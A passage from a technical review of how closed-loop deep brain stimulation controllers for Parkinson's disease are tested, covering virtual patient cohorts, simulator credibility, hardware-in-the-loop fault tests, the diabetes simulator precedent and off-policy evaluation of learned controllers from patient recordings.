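
next beta = beta + s × [L − g × (amplitude − 2.0) − beta] + noise

Here L is the beta level at 2.0 mA in the patient's present drug state, g is how much each extra milliampere lowers beta, and s is the share of the remaining distance that beta covers in one update. L, g and the noise correspond to the offset, gain and noise that Marks and colleagues recommend measuring. An engineer can estimate all three from one patient's recordings at a few amplitudes, which is not possible for most of the network's parameters. But a constant g overstates the effect of strong stimulation, because the response flattens at higher amplitudes.

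### Drawing a virtual cohort

A single simulated patient represents a population no better than a single real one, so engineers generate a virtual cohort by drawing each patient's parameters at random. They have to draw the parameters jointly because patients' characteristics are correlated.

Suppose L averages 31 units with a standard deviation of 3, and g averages 10 units per mA with a standard deviation of 4. A patient can't reach the target of 25 within the 3.0 mA limit if L − 25 is greater than g. If L and g vary independently, about 21% of the virtual patients can't reach the target. If patients with high beta also tend to respond strongly, with a correlation of 0.8, only about 5% can't reach it. A team that guessed the correlation could therefore misestimate how often its controller falls short by a factor of four.

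The best-known medical simulator, for type 1 diabetes, began with such a guess. When its developers built the 2008 version, reliable joint distributions existed only for adults without diabetes, so they kept the variances and correlations from those adults and changed some of the averages to suit diabetes (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014, *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*).

Random draws can also produce patients who could not exist. The 2013 version of the diabetes simulator discards virtual patients with implausible values, and those whose combination of values lies beyond the 95th percentile of distance from the average patient, after allowing for spread and correlation. But this kind of filter can remove patients who matter for safety testing. In the invented DBS cohort, about six patients in 1,000 would have a negative g, meaning that stimulation raises their beta.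 A plausibility filter would remove them, yet beta rose under strong stimulation in at least one real participant. The team should keep such patients as a separate stress test.

### Making the results credible

For closed-loop devices, the FDA recommends assessing a patient model with V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The standard starts from the context of use, a statement of the question the model will help answer and the part it will play. For the invented controller, the statement might be: "The simulation will show whether beta returns to within 3 units of target in the 90 seconds after levodopa wears off, in patients with subthalamic leads. Other evidence will show whether patients move better." Under the standard, a model needs more evidence when it weighs more heavily in a decision and when a wrong decision would do more harm. A model that replaces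 an animal study therefore needs more evidence than one used to choose between two prototypes.

Numerical checks, called verification, come next. A computer advances the equations in small time steps, and steps that are too long give wrong answers even if the equations are right. Suppose beta should cover half the distance to its new level in five seconds. With the simplest method, a single five-second step covers 69% of the distance, one-second steps cover 53%, and tenth-of-a-second steps cover 50.2%. Engineers shorten the step until the answer stops changing by an amount that matters. In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, a real-time version of the diabetes simulator differed from the original by about 0.04 millimoles of glucose per litre in virtual children and 0.02 in virtual adults. These errors are too small to matter because glucose sensors can't resolve differences below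 0.1.

Validation compares the model's predictions with data not used to build it. For the DBS model, a team could fit L, g and s to each patient's readings at 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 mA, predict beta at 3.0 mA, and then measure it. Good agreement across patients from another hospital would support the cohort as well as the equation. The FDA also asks whether the validation data suit the context of use. If the data come from animals, as for the Duke network model, the team has to justify extending the result to people.

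Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to find out which ones matter. In the invented cohort, the output is the share of patients who can't reach the target within the 3.0 mA limit.

| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Share who can't reach target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 21% |
| Average g (units per mA) | 10 | 8 | 34% |
| Average g (units per mA) | 10 | 12 | 12% |
| Average L (units) | 31 | 30 | 16% |
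| Average L (units) | 31 | 32 | 27% |
| Correlation between L and g | 0 | 0.8 | 5% |

The team should therefore focus on measuring g and its correlation with L. The last step, uncertainty quantification, estimates how far the remaining unknowns could move the result. With 1,000 virtual patients, the random margin around 21% is about 2.5 percentage points. Varying the inputs in the table moves the result between 5% and 34%. Simulating a million patients would nearly eliminate the random margin but would not narrow this wider range.

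### Learned controllers tested in simulation

The 2020 Duke controller used actor-critic learning, in which one neural network (the actor) chooses the stimulation and another (the critic) estimates the resulting reward. It produced a new pattern of pulses every two seconds, averaging 45 pulses per second. The reward was 100 if the error index and beta power were both below their thresholds, 1 if only one was, and −1 if neither was. Training ran for up to 250 episodes of 50 steps, or about seven hours of simulated time.

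In a ten-second test with stimulation on for the last eight seconds, the learned pattern lowered the error index and beta power well below their levels with evenly spaced pulses at 45 Hz. Evenly spaced pulses at 180 Hz lowered both further but used four times as many pulses. So pulse timing mattered in this model, and a learning program could find a useful pattern that nobody had designed.

The Duke controller could not run in a patient as designed because it takes the error index as an input. Carter, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* that nobody can calculate the error index in a person, since the pulses arriving from the cortex are unknown. They instead trained a controller on pallidal signals, mainly the strength of slow fluctuations in the cells' synaptic conductance, which reflects input from other cells. They compared this controller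 with continuous stimulation at 130 Hz.

| Simulated brain | Conductance measure | Beta power | Stimulation use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2,200 | 348,000 | none |
| Parkinson's, no stimulation | 3,140 | 896,000 | none |
| Parkinson's, continuous stimulation | 1,360 | 361,000 | 494 |
| Parkinson's, learned controller | 1,260 | 336,000 | 341 |

The learned controller used 31% less stimulation than continuous stimulation and lowered beta by 7% more. It also pushed the conductance measure to little more than half its healthy level. The reward kept increasing as the measure fell, even below the healthy level, so the controller was rewarded for moving the simulated brain further from health. The measure is also harder to obtain than the paper's emphasis on real-world signals implies, because a DBS lead records the summed activity of many cells and conductance would have to be inferred from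 it.

Carter and colleagues also tried to rebuild an earlier learned controller as a baseline. The earlier study had not given its formula for the error index, so they used one from another paper. Their results differed significantly from the published ones, and they dropped the comparison. Such results are hard to check unless researchers also publish the simulator and the scoring code.

Ravivarapu and colleagues (2025) aimed to reduce the amount of training a controller needs. Their simulator adds the cortex and the striatum to the network. Every two milliseconds the controller either delivers a pulse or withholds it, and a separate model predicts rewards so that the controller learns more from each trial. It trained for 150 episodes of 60 milliseconds, or nine seconds of simulated brain activity in all. That is impressively little training, but one cycle of a 13 Hz beta rhythm lasts 77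 milliseconds, so no episode covered a full cycle of the slowest beta.

The baseline was a standard version of the same learning method. To imitate disease that progresses at different rates, the team changed the simulator's random seed every 10, 20, 50 or 75 steps. Average beta power was 326, 309, 304 and 302 with the new controller, against 364, 366, 332 and 328 with the baseline. The new controller did better at every interval, but a new seed only changes the simulator's random numbers, whereas disease progression would change the dopamine-related currents or the connections between cells. The study also didn't compare the controller with continuous stimulation or a threshold rule, so it doesn't show whether the controller improves on what patients already have.

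All of these designs stimulate the subthalamic nucleus and record from the pallidum. This would usually require leads in both places, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet common in clinical practice. This arrangement avoids most of the stimulation artefact that a real device has to remove. The training episodes in the Duke, Carter and Ravivarapu studies were also short. The longest lasted 100 seconds, while levodopa wears off over many minutes.

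### Learning the simulator's mistakes

Each of those three studies trained and tested its controller on the same simulator. Training favours the behaviour that scores best, and some of that behaviour may depend on an error in the simulator. Testing on the same simulator can't reveal this, because it contains the same error.

In the simple beta model, suppose a patient's beta is stable at 25 units with stimulation at 2.2 mA and g at 15. Levodopa wears off, beta jumps to 29.5, and the patient now needs 2.5 mA. The controller changes the amplitude by k times the gap between beta and target, and training chooses k. In the fast simulator, beta settles completely before the next reading. In the slow simulator, beta covers half the remaining distance at each update, and each reading reaches the controller one update late. The slow version is closer to the 13-second delay measured in patients. The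 example leaves out noise and the safety layer's limit on each rise in amplitude.

| Rule | Average gap from target over 12 readings, fast simulator | Same, slow simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle, k = 0.02 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Medium, k = 0.04 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Aggressive, k = 0.067 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

Training on the fast simulator would select the aggressive rule, which scores perfectly there because it corrects the whole gap in one step. In the slow simulator the ranking reverses completely, so the aggressive rule scores worst, and beta keeps swinging between about 20 and 30. A neural network has many more ways to depend on a simulator's quirks, and they would be much harder to spot.

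The FDA generally expects the design and evaluation models to differ. A simple model may be enough for designing the controller, but the evaluation model should cover a wider range of responses, disturbances and interactions. It would be good for a separate group to build the evaluation simulator from different patients' data and run the locked controller on it once. Engineers can also vary g, s and the delay at random during training, so that the controller gains little by exploiting any single value.

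Neither measure helps with an error that both simulators share. If every model assumes that more stimulation lowers beta, a controller can pass the tests on all of them and still respond dangerously in a patient whose beta rises with more stimulation.

### Connecting the real device

A purely virtual test also simulates the device. Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces the simulated device with the real one, which runs in real time while a computer plays the part of the patient. For a DBS device, the work goes as follows:

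1. Connect the stimulator's output to resistors that stand in for tissue, and measure the current that flows.
2. Feed that measurement into the patient model, which calculates the next stretch of brain signal.
3. Convert the signal to a voltage, shrink it to about a microvolt, add heartbeat and stimulation artefacts, and apply it to the device's recording inputs.
4. Measure the delay and error that the test rig itself adds, using a known signal, and allow for them in the results.
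5. Repeat the step-response test from the virtual stage. If the results differ, find out why before going on.
6. Introduce faults one at a time, then in combination.

The fourth step is necessary because a rig that adds delay makes a good controller look bad, and a rig with an unrealistically clean signal makes a bad one look good. The FDA also wants worst-case tests on the final finished device. Makers of insulin controllers already simulate sensor dropouts, large calibration errors and communication failures, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*. A comparable set for the invented DBS controller might be:

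| Fault | How the rig produces it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | Hold the signal back by 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds | No growing oscillation |
| Lost signal | Disconnect the recording input | Fallback mode within 30 seconds |
| Frozen signal | Replay the same five seconds over and over | Fallback mode within 30 seconds |
| Intermittent loss | Cut the signal for 25 seconds in every 35 | Fallback mode within 10 minutes |
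| Saturated output | Raise the resistance from 1,000 to 4,000 ohms | Current starts to fall within one update of beta dropping below target |

The delay test shows how much delay a rule tolerates, as well as whether it passes. In the slow simulator, the gentle rule settles when readings arrive up to 20 seconds late, but at 25 seconds its oscillations grow until they reach the amplitude limits. The medium rule already fails at 10 seconds.

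The safety layer described earlier would fail the frozen-signal and intermittent-loss tests. Its exit criterion requires 30 seconds of missing or implausible readings. A frozen reading of 28 is plausible, so the gentle rule would add 0.06 mA every five seconds until a limit stopped it. With the intermittent fault, the signal never disappears for a full 30 seconds, although the controller has no valid reading 71% of the time. Checking for readings that don't vary at all, and for the total time lost in each hour, would catch both faults.

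In the saturation test, a 10-volt limit on the stimulator holds the current to 2.5 mA, whatever the controller requests. Suppose the gentle rule's request has climbed to 3.0 mA when levodopa takes effect and beta drops to 20. The request falls by 0.1 mA per update, so 25 seconds pass before the current starts to fall. If the learned controller's internal request had reached 4.5 mA, the delay would be 100 seconds. Engineers call this windup. Calculating each new request from the delivered current prevents it.

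Published learned controllers have undergone only part of such testing. The Duke team ran its brain model in real time on a programmable chip, but the controller received digitized signals from it, so the set-up didn't test a recording amplifier. Gupta and colleagues instead ran their controller on two small microcontrollers to measure its energy use. Their algorithm needs no advance training and settled on a setting in under two minutes, though in a patient it would do this by trial and error. Ravivarapu and colleagues cut their controller from 65 to 33 megabytes by storing its numbers less precisely, and it kept its advantage in simulation. Such rounding may make the controller behave differently from the one engineers trained, which is a good reason to test the version that will go into the implant.

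### What animal studies add

Animal tests can reveal effects missing from a model's equations. A model in which stimulation always lowers beta would not have produced the surge that researchers saw in the sheep. Animal tests also show how tissue reacts to the implant and whether the device can record through real artefacts.

The FDA recommends using animal studies for questions that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies can't answer. Makers should justify the choice of species, list the differences from human anatomy and physiology, and explain any difference in how long the device is in use. Animal studies meant to show safety must follow the agency's good laboratory practice rules.

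The main weakness of animal studies is their small size. If a controller works in all six animals of a study, its true failure rate could still be as high as 39%. Testing 300 virtual patients without a failure would lower that limit to about 1%, but only if the simulator were accurate. Animals also can't report side effects such as slurred speech or mood changes. The Duke team planned to move from the chip to live animals, and a later project, *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023), tested controllers in people.

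### The diabetes precedent

The FDA has accepted simulation in place of animal trials for preclinical tests of insulin controllers. These controllers are part of an artificial pancreas, which adjusts an insulin pump according to a glucose sensor in people with type 1 diabetes. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator for testing the control rules, and the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in January 2008. In April 2008 the agency allowed a clinical trial of an insulin controller to begin based on simulated tests alone, according to Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009), in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*.

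The simulator's makers wrote that the FDA had accepted it only for certain types of preclinical experiment, and that it would be premature to say it had FDA approval. They also stressed that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in patients. The simulation replaced animal testing, but trials in people still had to follow.

The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. It also models the sensor and the pump, including their errors and delays. To check the sensor model, Kovatchev and colleagues compared simulated errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. Errors between −10 and 0 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) made up 34.6% of the real readings and 36% of the simulated ones, and the other ranges matched about as well.

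The team also used the simulator for a test that would be unethical in a person. They simulated a pump stuck at its maximum rate until it had emptied its reservoir of 300 units of insulin into the patient. In a virtual patient at the 99th percentile of insulin sensitivity, glucose took 37.5 minutes to fall from 110 to 70 mg/dl, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. The same fall took more than two hours in a virtual patient with very low sensitivity. Designers can use such figures to work out how quickly an alarm has to respond.

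Later versions of the simulator corrected serious gaps. Dalla Man and colleagues found that the 2008 equations described low glucose poorly because they did not account for the increase in insulin's effect when glucose drops below a certain level. Low glucose is the main danger of giving too much insulin, so the accepted simulator was weak where safety mattered most. Its makers did not submit a correction to the FDA until 2013. The 2008 and 2013 versions also did not account for the time of day, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. The 2017 version added daily variation, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*.

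### Whether the brain could have a similar simulator

No brain simulator appears to have comparable FDA acceptance for testing DBS controllers. One reason is that glucose is more directly tied to harm, since very low glucose is itself an emergency. A DBS simulator predicts beta activity, which is only a proxy for the patient's condition.

The dose is also harder to model, because insulin reaches the whole body through the blood, whereas the effect of a current depends on the lead's position to within a millimetre or two. Population data are also scarcer. The diabetes team could start from measured joint distributions, even if they came from people without diabetes. The DBS studies described here used no virtual cohort, and their networks did not represent individual patients. Marks and colleagues add that stimulation can act through several mechanisms, including slow changes in the nervous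 system, so a model fitted to a few minutes of recording may be wrong about the following months.

The diabetes simulator was far from complete when the FDA accepted it, but it had a limited purpose, and the alternative was a small animal study that would have represented the variety of patients less well. A DBS simulator could have a limited purpose too. Whether a loop oscillates when readings arrive late, or whether a device enters its fallback mode, depends mostly on delays, gains and noise, all of which researchers can measure. Implants that record beta activity at home could supply the missing distributions. Rats and sheep are also doubtful stand-ins for a person with Parkinson's disease, so even a modest simulator could improve on animal tests.

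A neural network trained on those home recordings can be a misleading simulated patient. If a device raises the amplitude when beta is high, the recordings will contain strong stimulation and high beta together. A network could forecast such data accurately while wrongly learning that stimulation raises beta, and a controller trained against it would learn to withhold treatment. Diabetes researchers have met the same problem. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (2026) calls for checking that a learned patient model responds plausibly to changes in insulin and food before using it to test treatments.

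The case for using a DBS simulator is therefore good for testing stability and fault handling, but poor for showing clinical benefit. A team that wanted regulators to accept a simulator could fit it to patients at several hospitals, then publish its predictions for patients at another hospital before recording from them. The predictions would have to include beta at amplitudes the model had not been fitted to, the speed of the response, and the share of patients in whom beta rises.

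## Estimating performance from recorded data

A simulator can be wrong about a particular patient. The patient's own recordings show what actually happened, but only under the controller that was running at the time. Off-policy evaluation uses these recordings to estimate how a different controller would have performed. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers call a controller a policy.

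Engineers first divide the recordings into steps. Each step has a state (what the controller could observe, such as the last few beta readings), an action (the amplitude it set) and a reward (a score for what happened next). The rewards in a session add up to its return. Many studies count later rewards for less, using a factor γ below 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The task is to estimate the new controller's average return from sessions that the old controller ran.

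### Three estimators

Suppose a log contains 100 decisions at the same high beta level. The old controller chose at random, picking 2.4 mA 80 times and 2.8 mA 20 times. A movement score out of 10 averaged 5 after 2.4 mA and 8 after 2.8 mA, so the old controller averaged 5.6. The new controller would choose 2.8 mA 75% of the time.

Importance sampling reweights the recorded decisions to match the new controller's habits. Each weight is the new controller's probability of taking the action divided by the old one's. That is 0.75 ÷ 0.20 = 3.75 for 2.8 mA and 0.25 ÷ 0.80 = 0.3125 for 2.4 mA. For a whole session, the weights of all its steps multiply:

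w = [π(a₁|s₁) ÷ β(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) ÷ β(a_T|s_T)]

estimate = (w₁G₁ + … + w_N G_N) ÷ N

Here π(a|s) is the new controller's probability of taking action a in state s, β(a|s) is the old controller's, G is a session's return, T is the number of steps and N is the number of sessions. The old controller must sometimes have taken every action the new one would take, and its probabilities of taking those actions must be known. The recorded state must also include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.

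A model-based estimator instead fits a model that predicts the next state and reward, runs the new controller inside it, and averages the returns. It assumes the model is accurate for the states and actions the new controller would reach. A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches by starting from the model's estimate and adding the weighted average of the model's errors on the recorded data. It needs only the weights or the model to be right, not both.

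In the example, suppose the model correctly predicts a score of 5 at 2.4 mA but predicts 7 instead of 8 at 2.8 mA.

| Estimator | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | (20 × 3.75 × 8 + 80 × 0.3125 × 5) ÷ 100 | 7.25 |
| Model-based | 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 5 | 6.5 |
| Doubly robust | 6.5 + 20 × 3.75 × (8 − 7) ÷ 100 | 7.25 |

The true value is 7.25, so the correction removed the model's error. If the old controller had never chosen 2.8 mA, the log would have contained no data for correcting that error.

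*Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, lists all three among the usual methods. It reports that studies still evaluate controllers inconsistently, which makes results hard to compare.

### How the weights collapse

Unequal weights make the data worth less than they appear. A common approximation is

effective sample size = number of sessions ÷ mean squared weight

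In the one-step example, the mean squared weight is 2.89, so 100 decisions give an effective sample size of about 35. If each step's weight is independent of the others, the mean squared weights multiply over a session, so the effective sample size shrinks as the session gets longer.

Suppose the old controller chooses between two amplitudes by tossing a coin, and the new one picks the higher amplitude about 61% of the time. The two controllers are very similar, and the mean squared weight per step is only 1.05. With 1,000 recorded sessions, the result is:

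| Steps per session | Mean squared weight | 1,000 sessions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 952 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 614 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 87 |
| 100 | 131 | 8 |
| 300 | 2.3 million | less than 1 |

A ten-minute session with a decision every two seconds has 300 steps. A team would need about 18 million recorded sessions, or roughly 350 years of recording, to get the equivalent of eight sessions.

Locked controllers are even harder to evaluate from recorded data, because they always choose the same amplitude in the same state. A session recorded under the coin-tossing controller has a weight above zero only if every toss matched the locked controller's choice. The mean squared weight doubles with each step, so after ten steps 1,000 sessions give about as much information as one.

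One partial remedy is per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the steps up to that point, so early rewards keep moderate weights. Another is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which prevents extreme estimates but introduces bias. A third is to estimate how much more often the new controller would visit each combination of state and action than it appears in the recorded data. This replaces the long product with a single ratio, but that ratio has to be learned from the same limited data. The simplest remedy is to make fewer decisions. A controller that changes amplitude every ten minutes makes only 30 choices in five hours.

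### A learned model of the patient

Engineers at Duke University chose the model-based route because the weights vary so much over long sessions. Gao, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Learning-based Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers*, describe a latent model, which represents the brain's condition by a short list of hidden numbers. It works as follows:

1. One neural network, the encoder, turns the current state into a probability distribution over the hidden numbers.
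2. A second network, the decoder, takes a sample from that distribution and the chosen action, and predicts the next state and reward.
3. Training adjusts both networks so that the recorded next states and rewards become as likely as possible. A penalty keeps the hidden numbers close to a standard bell curve.
4. The new controller runs against the trained model for 50 episodes, and its average return is the estimate.

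The team tested the method on the basal ganglia network model in place of a patient. Four partly trained controllers produced 12,000 two-second steps of data, or nearly seven simulated hours. The team then estimated the returns of 20 controllers that adjusted the pulse pattern and 20 that adjusted the frequency. The latent model had smaller errors and ranked the controllers better than two methods based on importance sampling, and its advantage was clearest with at least 9,000 steps of data.

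The test was easier than it sounds. Sixteen of the 20 controllers in each group were random blends of a fully trained controller and one of the partly trained ones that had produced the data, so the recordings already contained many of their actions. The team also set γ to 0.5, which puts 94% of the return's total weight on the first four steps, or eight seconds, of control.

A second experiment came closer to how a clinic might use the method. The simulated patient was available only every fifth training episode, and the latent model chose which of four candidate controllers to run. Its choices led to higher rewards than random choices did.

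### The four-patient study

*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023) reports a clinical test of the approach in four people with Parkinson's disease. Each had an investigational Medtronic implant, the Summit RC+S, with leads in both the subthalamic nucleus and the pallidum. Every two seconds the implant sent its brain recording to a tablet, which calculated beta, ran the neural network controller and sent back a stimulation amplitude.

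The state was the last ten beta readings, covering 20 seconds. The action, a, was the amplitude as a share of the patient's continuous setting. The reward was

- −0.3a if beta was below a threshold
- −1 − 0.3a if beta was at or above it

Cutting the amplitude from 100% to 60% therefore gains 0.12 per step. The net gain is positive as long as beta crosses the threshold in fewer than 12 extra steps per hundred. The formula does not include speech, tremor or the patient's opinion.

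The program trained offline, learning from stored data between visits instead of experimenting on the patient. The first data came from a controller that chose amplitudes at random between a minimum and the continuous setting. Each patient then came in about once a month and tried two to four learned controllers in a day, in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes. The team added the new recordings to that patient's data, improved the best controllers or trained new ones, and tested those at the next visit. The program trained controllers separately for each patient, so the study does not show whether a controller trained on one patient would work for a new patient.

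The team also trained a small network to imitate each large one. Based on the reported layer sizes, the large network needs about 124,000 multiplications per decision and the small one about 410. This difference matters if the controller is to run on an implant.

The FDA had granted an exemption for investigational use, an ethics board had approved the protocol, and clinical experts supervised every session. No controller could exceed the continuous amplitude that clinicians had already set. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023), a companion paper from the Duke group, gives the minimum amplitude as 40% of the maximum for one patient and 60% for the other three. Sessions without stimulation usually lasted only five minutes to limit discomfort.

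| Minutes of testing | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous stimulation | 84 | 145 | 135 | 124 | 488 |
| Learned controllers, large network | 97 | 80 | 115 | 119 | 411 |
| Learned controllers, small network | 97 | 182 | 115 | 98 | 492 |
| No stimulation | 36 | 52 | 39 | 48 | 175 |

The learned controllers ran for about 15 hours in total. They used 20% to 55% less stimulation energy than continuous stimulation, a statistically significant difference in every participant. The team also compared average beta, the speed of opening and closing the hand, tremor measured by a smartwatch, and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 10. The learned controllers did not differ significantly from continuous stimulation on most of these measures, while sessions without stimulation usually did.

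The energy saving alone is weak evidence of learning, because the amplitude limits guaranteed some saving. If energy rises with the square of amplitude, a controller that chose at random between 60% and 100% would save about 35%. The more important claim is that the learned controllers were non-inferior in controlling symptoms. But the paper tested for a difference, and failing to find one doesn't show that any loss is small. With ten sessions per controller, the difference would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations, which is large, for such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study also didn't compare the controllers with a threshold rule, so it can't show that learning added anything to a simpler adaptive device.

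The study also did not show that the battery would last longer. The whole system, including the tablet, ran for 220 to 227 minutes with the learned controllers and 247 minutes with a controller that chose amplitudes at random.

The team built an improved latent model for each participant to make the off-policy estimates. In the 2022 version, each predicted state became the input for the next prediction, so errors accumulated over a long session. The new version tracked the latent variables directly from step to step and also predicted end-of-session hand speed, tremor and rating. The team used it to estimate the returns of six controllers per participant, then compared the estimates with the returns measured in the clinic. The new model generally ranked the controllers better than two methods based on importance sampling, and the controller it ranked highest usually came closer to the best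 achievable return than theirs did. Gao (2024) reports in *Learning for Control and Decision Making toward Medical Autonomy* that the group later extended the work to five participants and that the estimates again identified high-performing controllers.

### Predicting what patients report

A patient gives one rating at the end of a session with 300 or more steps, so most steps have no human score. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* uses a neural network to divide each session's score among its steps. The step scores must add up to the session's score, and steps that the latent model represents similarly should get similar scores. Any standard estimator can then use the step scores.

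The session score weighted satisfaction rating at 50%, and hand speed and tremor at 25% each. For each of four patients, the researchers measured the true average score of six controllers, testing each controller in the clinic for more than 100 minutes. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Fitted Q-evaluation learns the expected future score of each action directly from the recordings, without modelling how the patient's signals change.

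| Patient | Training reward against measured session score | Importance sampling, score only at the end | Importance sampling, score spread over steps | Fitted Q-evaluation, score spread over steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| B | −0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Spreading the score improved importance sampling in all four patients. However, with six controllers, a rank correlation must reach about 0.83 to be unlikely by chance, and only patient C's estimates reached that level. The data were also limited, because most of the learned controllers that had explored the settings earned at most 60% of the return of the controllers under test.

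In every patient, the controller with the second-best training reward had the worst session score. In patient A that score was 105, compared with 187 for the best controller, and in patient D it was 66, compared with 155. One of the six controllers held the amplitude at its minimum, which may explain some of these cases because the reward favours low amplitude. Even a perfect estimate of the training reward would have ranked the worst-scoring controller second. An off-policy estimate for a DBS controller should therefore predict an outcome that the patient would notice, as well as the beta-based reward.

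### What the recordings leave out

If a patient has never received 2.9 mA, the log contains no data on its effect. A model will still estimate the effect by extending the trend from lower amplitudes, but that trend may reverse. In one participant described earlier, beta rose with stronger stimulation, and a log that stopped below the turning point would not have shown the rise.

A log may also leave out the reason for a setting. Suppose a patient turns the amplitude up on the handset when levodopa wears off, and the log records the amplitude but not the drug. These invented movement scores cover 200 hours:

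| Amplitude | Levodopa working | Levodopa worn off | Average in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 mA | 8 (90 hours) | 3 (10 hours) | 7.5 |
| 2.8 mA | 8 (10 hours) | 5 (90 hours) | 5.3 |

The higher amplitude never does harm, and it helps when the drug has worn off. With equal time in each drug state, a fixed 2.8 mA has a true average of 6.5 and a fixed 2.4 mA has a true average of 5.5. An estimate from this log would give 5.3 for 2.8 mA and 7.5 for 2.4 mA, which wrongly ranks the lower amplitude first. More hours of the same log would reduce the apparent uncertainty without correcting the error.

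Randomizing the amplitude breaks the link between it and the drug state, which is a strength of the Duke data. But randomization doesn't help with drug states that the sessions never included. Participants took their medication at set times before testing, so the recordings can't show what happens overnight.

Delayed effects are also hard to capture. Two of the Duke participants had tremor that returned within seconds at low amplitude, which a ten-minute session can show, but a session that short would miss effects that build up over hours or weeks. The team ran a session of continuous stimulation between any two sessions with a learned controller, so some benefit of the continuous stimulation may have carried over and made the learned controller look better than it was.

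An estimate applies only to the lead position and tissue at the time of recording. In the one-millimetre example, the beta reading fell from 40 to 8 when the lead slipped. We could not predict from the earlier log how the new controller would respond to the lower reading, so a confirmed lead movement should invalidate the estimate.

### Conservative learning and confidence bounds

Offline learning tends to favour rarely tried actions whose few recorded outcomes happened to be good. Conservative methods instead score each action by a lower bound on its estimated reward. Suppose one amplitude has an estimated reward of 6.0 with a standard error of 0.2, and a rarely tried one has 6.5 with a standard error of 0.8. Subtracting two standard errors gives 5.6 and 4.9, so the method chooses the well-tested amplitude.

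Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to adaptive DBS in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*. They used data from a patient in San Francisco whose brain signals were recorded every second but whose slowness was scored only every two minutes. The method uses both the scored and unscored data to estimate a cautious reward for each state and action, then applies ordinary offline learning. This requires the scored data to cover what the best controller would do, and the whole dataset to cover what any controller might do.

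The researchers fitted models to the patient's recordings and used them to simulate sessions lasting five hours and 20 minutes. Stimulation switched at random between 2.3 and 3.1 mA in ten-minute blocks, giving 160 scored observations and 19,200 unscored ones. Over 200 repetitions, the new method had an average total reward of −1,124, where closer to zero is better. The next best method averaged −1,142 and the worst −1,205.

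The comparison was done entirely in simulation, using models of one patient. The 19,200 observations contain only 32 random choices of amplitude. The comparison covered six learning methods but not continuous stimulation or the patient's existing controller. But the study shows a practical way to use the many hours of recordings without symptom scores, and its random blocks would be feasible in a clinic.

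Conservative learning makes a controller less likely to exploit gaps in the data, but it can't correct a misleading log. In the levodopa example, the controller would still choose 2.4 mA. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) also warns that algorithmic conservatism is not "a certificate of clinical safety". It recommends reporting several estimators, the effective sample size, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. After replay and simulation, it calls for validation on outside data, then a silent stage in which the system runs without affecting care.

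*PERRY* (2025) offers two ways to calculate confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data, which could suit DBS because real sessions are few. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support* (2026) proposes reporting an interval for actions that the clinical data don't support. In a simple version of this idea, if rewards lie between 0 and 10, and 80% of the new controller's steps have support in the data and average 7, the remaining 20% could average anything from 0 to 10. The overall average then lies between 5.6 and 7.6, and more recordings of the same kind won't narrow that range.

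*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the confidence interval as a check before deployment. A narrow interval centred above the old controller's value favours going ahead, while a wide one means the data can't support a confident claim. The paper also explains that evaluating one controller is easier than finding the best one because the data need to cover only the states and actions that this controller would reach.

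### When an estimate justifies a first test

In a first supervised test, the clinician stays in the room, the session lasts minutes, and the patient can return to continuous stimulation at once. The amplitude limits provide most of the protection, and the off-policy estimate mainly helps the team choose which controller to test. Such a test requires less evidence than sending a patient home with the controller, which an off-policy estimate alone should never justify.

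A reasonable rule is to go ahead only if all of these hold:

1. The patient has already received every amplitude the controller can choose, in similar states and drug conditions, and the safety layer blocks anything else.
2. The recordings include some randomly chosen amplitudes, or they log every known reason for a change, including medication.
3. The estimate predicts a patient outcome as well as beta, and two different kinds of estimator agree on it.
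4. The lower end of the 95% interval is no worse than the patient's present treatment by more than a margin set in advance.
5. The lead and its impedance have not changed since the recordings.

Suppose the outcome is the satisfaction rating, its standard deviation between sessions is 2 points, and the margin is half a point. The three candidates are hypothetical, and all meet the other conditions except where noted in the table.

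| Candidate | Estimated change in rating | Effective sessions | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 | 80 | −0.3 to +0.5 | Test |
| B | +0.6 | 8 | −0.8 to +2.0 | Collect more data |
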